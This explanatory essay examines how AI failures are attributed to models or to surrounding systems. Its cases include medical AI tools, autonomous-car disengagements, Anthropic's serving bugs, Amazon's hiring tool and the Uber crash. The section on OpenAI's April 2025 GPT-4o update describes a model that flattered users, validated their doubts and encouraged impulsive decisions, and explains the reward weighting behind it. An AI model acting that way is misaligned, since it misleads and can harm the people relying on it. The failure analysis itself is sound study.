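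According to OpenAI, more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. Dividing eight by that number would be meaningless, because the users live all over the world and ANSM suspects that it never hears about many French cases. A case enters the record only if the patient has a bad reaction, connects it with the AI's advice and tells somebody who files a report. Clubic also cites a 2024 study in which specialists judged 15 of ChatGPT-4's answers to 100 real patients' questions to be potentially dangerous. The patients couldn't tell which ones, so they would have had no reason to report them.

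The eight cases also have different causes. In some, a mistranslated drug name in a medical document led to the patient getting the wrong product. In an overdose, the model may have given a wrong dose, or the patient may have left out something important or misread a correct answer. According to Entrevue, France's health authority pointed out in April 2026 how much the answers depend on the question's wording and the information supplied. An investigator would need the conversation to tell these explanations apart.

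### The sepsis model

Hospitals know how many patients they treat, so they can calculate proper rates. The best-known example is a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold it to hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

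Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had told customers to expect 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong and colleagues had the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, but not Epic's code or training data, so they could measure the failure but not locate its cause. The definition of sepsis probably contributed, since Epic had developed the model with billing codes and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. A model can predict billing codes quite well and still do badly on clinical criteria, even if its code has no defects.

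Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) better explained the original version's weakness by looking at when it gave its scores. Its AUROC was 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For scores from before doctors had recognised the problem, it was close to 0.5, the level of chance.

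The model had apparently learned to detect doctors' suspicions, for instance from an order for a blood culture. Such signs do correlate with illness and the software handled them correctly, but a doctor who has already ordered the test doesn't need the alert. This looks like a functional insufficiency, and the researchers could find it only because hospital records show what doctors did and when.

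### Accuracy after deployment

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the same model's alerts in the weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the model's alerts off in April 2020. These counts don't prove that the model became less accurate, since COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, but staff had more alerts to deal with even though nobody had changed the model.

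The software around a model can also make it less accurate after deployment. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Otles, Oh and colleagues (2021) followed a model that predicts hospital-acquired infections. Its AUROC was 0.778 on stored records from one year and 0.767 in live use the next. The patients had changed, but so had the data feed. The stored records came from a research database that the live system didn't use.

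Otles and colleagues also extracted the second year's data from the research database. This let them isolate the effect of the software by comparing the two feeds for the same patients, and the effect of time by comparing the two years through the same feed. Most of the drop came from the software. However, the drop is small enough to be due to chance, so the study's method is more useful than its measured result.

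### Summaries of patient records

Epic now also supplies tools that generate text, including Epic IP Insights, which summarises a patient's record for the doctor. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated it across seven hospitals in a 2026 preprint, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. An automated detector split the summaries into small claims and flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven in a summary of 60 claims.

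The reliability of this rate depends on the detector. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries and validated it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on all but nine of 295 claims (96.95%). At that disagreement rate, the true hallucination rate would be about 8.7% if every disagreement were a false alarm, and about 14.8% if every one were a missed hallucination. Five summaries are also very few to represent the other 671. The rate is still high enough to worry about, but it isn't directly comparable to the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found for GPT-4's notes, because they counted sentences and had doctors check every one.

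The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Long records are repetitive, and writing a summary involves choosing what to read, so Yesil Science's charge of cherry-picking seems too harsh without knowing which notes the tool skipped. If the tool missed something important because of a fixed limit on the number of notes, an engineer could find that limit and raise it without changing the model.

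When the tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. If a doctor reports that the tool invented a symptom, others may therefore not be able to reproduce the error. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

Tracking how much doctors edit AI drafts is a cheaper way to measure quality, but it can be misleading. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 admissions in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI's. Doctors seem to check polished text less, so a low edit rate can mean that errors are getting through.

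In MedAgentBrief, another hospital tool, one kind of error had several causes. epocrates reports missing information at 25%, factual mistakes at 20% and made-up content at 2%. Some of the missing items concerned events that happened after the program wrote its overnight draft. Others were in laboratory or pathology data stored outside the clinical notes, and the rest were details the model had not prioritised. Writing the draft later would address the first group, and connecting the program to more data would address the second. Only the third group is clearly a model failure, but all three look the same to the doctor who finds the gap.

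### Why test drivers take over

Hospitals rarely publish the causes of errors in bulk, but car companies have to give a reason for each disengagement in California. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) reports that in one analysis, faults caused only 14% of disengagements, while functional insufficiencies caused 69%. These figures very probably come from the work behind *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024), which found insufficiencies to be five times as common as faults. All four people who wrote *The Safety Shell* also worked on that paper.

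Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements from the state's 2021 reports. They counted a disengagement as a fault only if the report clearly claimed a software, hardware or other systematic fault. If the system had correctly handed over control without danger, they put the case in a separate group. They could use over 90% of the data, although they say the reports are often ambiguous because companies give different amounts of detail.

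This rule makes faults look rarer than they are. Suppose a car fails to detect a cyclist because a programmer mixed up two camera coordinates. If the company writes "cyclist not detected", the report does not clearly identify a fault, so the case will probably be counted as an insufficiency. The company may not have found the bug when it files the report.

Even if some apparent insufficiencies are really faults, insufficiencies probably still outnumber faults, because the gap is large. For the two to be equal, about 40% of the apparent insufficiencies (27.5 of the 69 percentage points) would have to be faults, which seems unlikely. The exact ratio of five to one is unreliable, though. If one in five apparent insufficiencies were a hidden fault, the ratio would fall to two to one.

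Fu and colleagues also watched 32 public videos of road tests, a little over ten hours in total. They found 71 situations in which the car misperceived its surroundings or planned incorrectly, and judged that 62 of them would have been dangerous if the driver hadn't stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. They ruled out faults because the car's display showed no fault warning, but this is weak evidence because some bugs trigger no warning.

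Fu and colleagues' list of 16 kinds of insufficiency is broader than the one used here. It includes a wrong map, which is usually a data fault, and a violation of traffic rules, which could easily come from a mistake in hand-written code. In their simulations, an overloaded graphics processor dropped video frames, and the software then missed objects. They treat the overload as a condition that triggers an insufficiency, but another engineer might classify it as a hardware or configuration fault. The label makes little practical difference here, because either way the fix would be to add computing power. It matters a great deal in the cyclist case, because retraining the model won't correct the coordinates.

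### What a device report can express

Makers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 of these reports about devices that use machine learning. They attributed 93% of the events to the device and 7% to the way people used it, but the events attributed to use were about four times as likely to involve harm. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events.

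"Problems with the data" can mean different things. A blurred scan may come from a patient who moved, a broken scanner or a defect in the software that prepares the image. If a radiologist could still use the scan but the model's training data contained nothing like it, the scan exposes a functional insufficiency.

MAUDE's main event types are death, injury, malfunction and other. A reporter can use these to describe a missed tumour, but not bias or drift, because each report covers a single event. Suppose a model misses 5% of tumours in men and 15% in women. Every missed tumour might produce a report of an inaccurate result, but no single report would be evidence of bias. To find bias, an analyst would need each patient's sex and the number of men and women scanned. To find drift, the analyst would need the number of scans the model read each month.

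Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*. They examined reports on AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023 and found that a few devices accounted for nearly all the reports. The other devices may be safe, or users may not recognize the devices' failures as malfunctions. A lack of reports doesn't show which is true, so an assurance case shouldn't cite an empty MAUDE search as evidence that a model is unbiased or that its accuracy hasn't declined.

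### Are most AI failures system failures?

Many engineers believe that most AI failures are not caused by the model. Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, writes that most real-world failures begin in the surrounding data pipelines, control logic, infrastructure and operations. He gives plausible examples, such as a change in a database's format, which can silently break a model's inputs, and a routing mistake, which can send requests to the wrong version.

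But he gives no counts, and his proposed formula doesn't imply the claim. It multiplies model quality by system integrity to get reliability. If the model is right 90% of the time and the surrounding system works 98% of the time, reliability is about 88% and most failures come from the model. If those numbers are reversed, most failures come from the system.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, does have counts. She collected 36 incidents from public sources such as court documents, company reports and the press, and added 14 composites based on anonymised company experiences. She then sorted all 50 into six classes. The 36 public incidents break down as follows:

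| Class | Incidents | Share | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 36% | Invented legal citations, leaked personal data |
| Integration | 10 | 28% | Prompt injection, out-of-date documents |
| Evaluation | 5 | 14% | Tests that don't match real use |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 11% | Exhausted memory, slow responses |
| Model drift | 4 | 11% | A supplier's unannounced model update |
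| Operational | 0 | 0% | No alert or no plan for a known problem |

(Bajaj's text puts safety and compliance at 26%, but that share includes the composites.)

The drift class is the only one in the table with "model" in its name, but it covers only changes in a model's behaviour after deployment. Failures of a model that was biased or prone to fabrication from the start have to be recorded in another class, so the 89% of failures outside the drift class are not necessarily all system failures.

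Invented citations are the clearest case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer submitted a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Bajaj classifies such incidents under safety and compliance because they have legal consequences and there was no check before submission. She says, "The system design failed; the model behaved as models do." Both claims are true, and either a lookup in a legal database or a model that didn't invent cases would have kept the citations out of the brief.

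This problem affects any attempt to count. Every wrong output that harms somebody has also got past a check that was missing or too weak. Someone who always codes the missing check will find that nearly every incident is a system failure, and someone who codes the origin of the wrong output will find many more model failures. With Bajaj's 36 incidents, the shares could move this far:

| Coding rule | Model | System |
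|---|---|---|
| Only model drift counts as a model failure | 4 (11%) | 32 (89%) |
| Two incidents of invented legal content and a Waymo lighting error count too | 7 (19%) | 29 (81%) |
| So does everything in safety and compliance | 18 (50%) | 18 (50%) |
| So does everything in integration | 28 (78%) | 8 (22%) |

The second row is a modest correction. Bajaj notes that hallucination was the mechanism in the two legal incidents, and the Waymo error was classified under evaluation because the test set hadn't covered the lighting conditions. The last two rows are upper limits because those classes include problems that no model causes, such as missing audit logs and out-of-date documents. The true share by origin lies somewhere in between, and finding it would require rereading all 36 incidents.

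Better agreement between coders wouldn't solve this. A second engineer labelled 20 of the incidents from the class definitions alone and matched Bajaj on all 20 (kappa = 1). Both classified the legal incidents by consequence. Their agreement shows that others can apply the rule, but someone using a different rule could be just as consistent and get different shares.

The choice of incidents also matters. Bajaj includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Horizon was conventional accounting software with code defects and no trained model, so it provides no evidence about where AI failures begin. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) take a narrower view in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They compared developers' concerns with 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection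 of harms and near-harms, and defined an AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by an AI component. That definition excludes outages that start in the network.

Bajaj's most quoted result, that 53% of the public incidents (19 of 36) were silent, holds up better. An incident was silent if no alert fired and somebody found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The 19 include all five evaluation failures, which her scheme defines as silent. Without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The share among all failures could well be higher, because incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the public record.

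Even a failure attributed to the model in an incident report may have originated in a code defect. Bajaj describes a mistake in TRL, a widely used library for training language models, that replaced a separate correction for each word fragment with one average for the whole text. The training curves looked normal, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with the published formula. If a model trained with that code later gave bad answers, the failure would almost certainly be attributed to the model in an incident report.

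Vardhan's claim is therefore still untested. Checking the data feed before retraining is reasonable, because it is quick and Otles and colleagues found most of their gap there. But the claim would be a poor reason to spend less on testing the model. Insufficiencies far outnumber faults in the disengagement records, which is some evidence against the claim, though those records come from test cars, whose main job is to interpret a street. A company could measure its own proportions by recording the origin of each wrong output and the check that failed to stop it in two separate fields, and counting both.

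## Investigations of single incidents

Investigators have to find the source of a wrong output before anyone can record it. Four well-known incidents show how they have done this: a period of bad answers from Anthropic's Claude, a flattering update to ChatGPT, a biased hiring tool at Amazon, and a fatal crash of an Uber test car. In all four, the first explanation was wrong or incomplete.

### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

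In early August 2025, some Claude users complained that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), these complaints were at first hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. By late August they were too frequent and persistent to dismiss, so Anthropic investigated and found three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

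The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some ordinary requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, went to servers set up for extremely long texts. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how requests were spread across servers made it much more common. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

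The second bug was a server misconfiguration on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should almost never have appeared, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic gives dates for this bug but not the share of requests it affected.

The third affected how Claude chooses each token. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% as the next word, "located" 6% and "Lyon" 1%. The software first finds the most likely candidates, then picks one at random according to their probabilities. If it drops "Paris" while sorting, it picks from the poor candidates that remain.

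Engineers saw the top token vanish in December 2024 and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. Some steps used the compact BF16 number format and others a more precise one, so different steps could give different tokens the highest probability. On 26 August 2025 they released a proper fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for Google's TPU chips. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this bug made a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens return completely wrong results. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the compiler bug was a dormant fault that a correct repair activated.

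The decisive evidence for the compiler bug was a short program that reproduced it, giving wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on an ordinary processor. This makes the program a small differential test. The bug was hard to find because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where it undid the change as a precaution.

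All the repairs were to software or settings, and none required retraining a model. Engineers corrected the routing, reversed the misconfiguration, and replaced the approximate search with an exact but slightly less efficient one.

Anthropic's standard tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault is also hard to detect when it affects only a small share of requests. Suppose misrouting lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.24 percentage points, while the score on a 1,000-question test typically varies by about 0.95 points by chance. If it affects 16%, accuracy falls by 4.8 points, which the same test would probably detect, but only if its questions pass through the faulty router. Anthropic therefore decided to run quality tests continuously on its live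 systems. Its privacy rules had also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that an outside engineer, Mike Hearn, was struck by an apparent absence of unit tests. He pointed out that the program for the compiler bug only printed its results and didn't check them automatically. The criticism is fair, since the right answer to "which of these numbers is largest?" is easy to specify, but a unit test would still have needed the right batch size and model configuration to catch the bug.

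Claude Code had another bad spell in March and April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes it to three changes in the product around the model, whose parameters were unaffected:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" because some users were waiting too long for answers. The Decoder reports that internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks.
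- On 26 March, a change meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, began deleting it at every turn. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's description of the result: Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive".
- On 16 April, a new instruction told the model to be less wordy. In combination with other changes to the prompt, it made the model worse at programming.

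Only the repeated deletion is clearly a code defect. The other two changes did what the engineers intended, but their effects were worse than expected. Anthropic says that at first neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found this account "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer one OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

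OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely. The relative weight of the signals strongly affects the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

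Some invented numbers show how this can happen without a mistake in the code. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Once the main signal's weight falls below about 57%, training favours flattery. The program still adds up the rewards correctly, but the formula no longer represents what the developers want.

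OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the launch, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

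The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had just been used in training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, so the test oracle would miss much the same faults as the reward. The expert testers provided a more independent check than the A/B test.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users did.

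Rolling back the model made sense because there was no faulty line of code to patch. The tendency to flatter was in the model's parameters, and removing it properly would have meant changing the rewards and retraining, with the usual risk of side effects. Rollback restored a version whose behaviour OpenAI and its users already knew.

A successful rollback doesn't establish which change was responsible. Besides the ratings signal, OpenAI's update included changes to memory and fresher data, and the company describes its explanation as an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". To test this explanation, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without the ratings signal and see whether the flattery disappeared, but it doesn't report doing so. Rollback also can't separate model failures from code defects, since it removes both if they arrived in the same update.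 Anthropic used rollback against two of its three bugs.

### A hiring tool that learned from past applications

The bias in Amazon's hiring tool became public in October 2018. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that the company had been working since 2014 on software that rated applicants from one to five stars. Its team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of past candidates' résumés, most of which came from men.

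By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruiting tool wasn't rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The obvious explanation was that the models had learned to penalise particular terms, and Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally.

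People familiar with the project told Dastin that this was no guarantee against other forms of discrimination. They had good reason for doubt, because the models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. Suppose each of 20 such verbs adds 0.05 stars, and the average man uses 12 of them and the average woman six. Men then score 0.3 stars higher on average, even though each verb has little effect and the word "women's" has none. With 50,000 terms, nobody could find every such combination by reading the list. A paired audit that changes only the name would miss this bias, just as it would miss a bias against career breaks.

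Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. This is right if the tool rewards resemblance, but a lack of women among past applicants isn't enough to bias a model that predicts who gets hired. If 800 men and 200 women apply and recruiters hire 10% of each, knowing that an applicant is a woman doesn't help the model predict the outcome. It would learn to score women lower if recruiters had hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women.

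Dastin doesn't say what outcome Amazon's models learned to predict, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct. If the models rewarded resemblance, the developers needed a different training goal. But if the models had learned from prejudiced decisions, a new goal based on the same decisions wouldn't have helped.

Amazon never found a fix it trusted. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random, and Dastin's sources blamed problems with the data. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017 and kept only a much reduced version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles.

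### Several causes in one fatal crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

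The operator behind the wheel looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators that she had been attending to a tablet that was part of her job, but the tablet's log showed no activity by her just before the crash, and a video service's records showed that a television programme had been streaming to her account throughout the trip. She could also have seen Herzberg earlier than the car's video suggested. Herzberg became visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, which seemed too late for anyone to react, but four nights later, under the same lighting, a police officer who drove the car slowly towards a stand-in could see the person from 637 feet away.

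The car's sensors had detected Herzberg well before the video showed her. The driving system's log gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
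| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. This was a limit of its perception, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Rules in ordinary code made the misclassification far more dangerous. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. If a pedestrian walks 1.5 metres to the right every second, two positions a second apart are enough to calculate her speed and predict that she will be six metres further on in four seconds. If her classification changes between those two positions, the software keeps only the latest one and can't calculate a speed. Herzberg's classification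 changed repeatedly, so the software repeatedly lost her earlier positions. The design also didn't explicitly assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although operators reported encountering such pedestrians and Uber trained operators for those encounters.

Another rule suppressed braking for one second when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, so that the software could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. The software didn't alert the operator when that second began. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within the software's braking limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Police measurements showed that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. A rough calculation suggests that braking this hard from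 1.2 seconds before impact, with a fifth of a second for the brakes to take hold, would have cut the impact speed to about 14 mph.

Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off in automated mode. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a closed-course test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, an unmodified car of the same model also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

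The operator was the last safeguard. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, while other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

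Each of these causes needed its own repair:

| Cause | Kind | What Uber changed |
|---|---|---|
| No correct classification | Limit of perception | Newer software |
| Discarded positions | Design decision in ordinary code | The software keeps them when the label changes |
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Incomplete specification | It added the goal |
| One-second delay, no braking to soften a crash | Design decision in ordinary code | It removed both rules |
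| Volvo's braking switched off | Configuration decision | The braking stays on, and Uber's radars use another frequency |
| Distracted operator | Human oversight | Two people per car, and a camera that detects inattention |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the programs did what their designers had decided they should do, so the failures were not code defects, even though engineers could find the rules and rewrite them without retraining anything. The missing goal is better described as a functional insufficiency, which covers incomplete specifications as well as technical limits. Such insufficiencies can therefore occur in handwritten code as well as in trained models, and a repair made in code doesn't prove that the cause was a coding mistake.

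### How much rests on the company's word

Outsiders can check little in these accounts. Only Anthropic has the logs behind the 0.8% and 16% figures, and only OpenAI knows how it weighted its reward signals. The claim about the compiler bug is the best supported of these claims, because Anthropic shared its test program with the engineers who had developed the search method. A company may also revise its account as it learns more. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) listed only two bugs. It did not mention the stray Thai and Chinese characters, although a week earlier engineers had already undone the change that caused them.

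Dastin relied on five people who spoke anonymously. Amazon told him that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Nobody outside the company can resolve this without the models or the training data.

The crash investigation is the most independent of the four, but it also depended on Uber, which supplied the log of classifications and the playback of the sensor data. Investigators could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's recorders, but those did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. After the crash, Uber ran the original sensor data through software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have recognised her as a pedestrian and braked more than four seconds before the impact. That version contained all the repairs to the prediction and emergency rules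 along with other changes, so even if the result is accurate, it can't show which change would have saved her.

Case reports also can't show how common each kind of cause is. Like bug reports, they mostly cover problems that somebody noticed and solved, and Anthropic says it doesn't normally publish this much technical detail. Four incidents are enough to show that a cause can occur, but counting them isn't a sound way to decide where to spend a testing budget.

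### A procedure for finding the cause

The investigations suggest an order for testing possible causes. The team can follow it only if they saved the failing input and recorded the model version, settings, system prompt and the server that handled the request.

1. Replay the input on a reference build, a version of the whole system that engineers have good reason to trust. If the failure disappears, something in the live system is probably responsible. If it remains, the reference may share the cause.
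2. Hold the model's parameters (engineers usually call them weights) fixed and vary the software. This includes the serving engine, the chip, the routing, the default settings and the prompt.
3. Hold the software fixed and vary the parameters, for example by loading last month's model into this month's system.
4. Compare the input data over time. If an unchanged system still handles old inputs well but fails on recent ones, the inputs have changed, or the right answers have.

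The second and third steps work best together, because sometimes only one combination fails. Suppose a team runs 500 prompts through each combination of old and new versions and counts the wrong answers. Three patterns are easy to interpret:

| Versions | New software at fault | New parameters at fault | Only the combination fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old parameters, old software | 4% | 4% | 4% |
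| Old parameters, new software | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| New parameters, old software | 4% | 12% | 4% |
| New parameters, new software | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Anthropic's compiler bug could produce the last pattern because it affected only certain model configurations. A team that changed only the parameters would see the failure appear with the new model and blame the training.

One replay is rarely enough to reveal an intermittent bug. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests at random, an engineer needs about 375 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The replays also have to follow the same path as real requests, because sending them straight to a correctly configured server would bypass a routing error.

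For GPT-4o, the third step would point to the new parameters but not identify what had gone wrong in training. The cause could be a reward signal, bad data or a bug in the training code. To find out which, the team has to inspect the data and code, then retrain with one change removed at a time. This is expensive for a large model, which may be why companies often stop at a rollback.

Amazon's tool is the hardest case for this procedure because there was no earlier, unbiased version to compare it with. It would probably have failed on every build, with both old and new résumés. When nothing the team varies changes the result, the next step is to examine the training examples and the training goal, and to compare how the model treats equally qualified men and women.

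For the Uber crash, engineers would replay the same sensor data while changing one rule at a time. They would keep the earlier positions in one replay, add the crossing goal in another, and remove the one-second delay in a third. They would also have to test combinations, because two changes might together prevent a crash that neither would prevent alone. Investigators also need records of what people did, because replaying the software would not show that the operator was watching television.

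## How safety standards and regulators apply the distinction

The cause of a failure also determines which safety rules apply to it. The division is clearest in the car industry, where ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctioning behaviour, in which the car's electronics or software don't work as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies, in which everything may work as designed but the design isn't good enough for the road. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that a car can meet ISO 26262 and still be dangerous because it perceives its surroundings badly.

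### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h in the rain when a woman steps into its lane 25 metres ahead, holding an umbrella low over her head. The accident then develops in five steps:

1. The model has an insufficiency. Its training images included very few people with umbrellas, so it recognises pedestrians mainly by their heads and shoulders.
2. A triggering condition exposes the insufficiency. The umbrella hides the woman's head and shoulders from the camera.
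3. The model gives a wrong output. The camera takes ten pictures a second, and the model finds no pedestrian in 12 pictures in a row.
4. The car behaves hazardously. It travels 16.7 metres without braking, which leaves 8.3 metres.
5. The woman gets hurt. Even with hard braking (0.8 g), the car needs 12.3 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 28 km/h.

If the model had missed only one picture, the car would have lost 1.4 metres and stopped in time. A useful safety requirement therefore has to limit how many pictures in a row the model can miss, as well as its average error rate.

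A code defect could cause the same accident. Suppose a bug makes the camera software send the model the same old picture for 1.2 seconds. The woman isn't in that picture, so the model correctly detects no pedestrian. The car behaves exactly as it did in the earlier case, but ISO 26262 classes this as malfunctioning behaviour. Fixing it requires a software patch, and adding umbrellas to the training data would not help.

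Under ISO 21448, engineers look for insufficiencies by repeating a cycle that Borg and colleagues summarise. They analyse each risk and, if it isn't acceptable, look for the conditions that trigger it. If the car responds badly to those conditions, they change the design. They then test the hazardous scenarios they know about and search for ones they don't. A test drive in the rain might reveal the previously unknown umbrella scenario. The carmaker could then add training images, rely more on radar, or switch the function off in heavy rain. Finally, the engineers estimate how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are, which is the hardest step because nobody can list them.

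### Extending both standards to AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI, ISO 26262 for malfunctioning behaviour and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Its stated scope covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The umbrella case is an output insufficiency, and the old picture is a systematic error. A memory fault that flips one bit in a model's parameters is a random hardware error, and it can make the model go wrong even though its code and training were correct.

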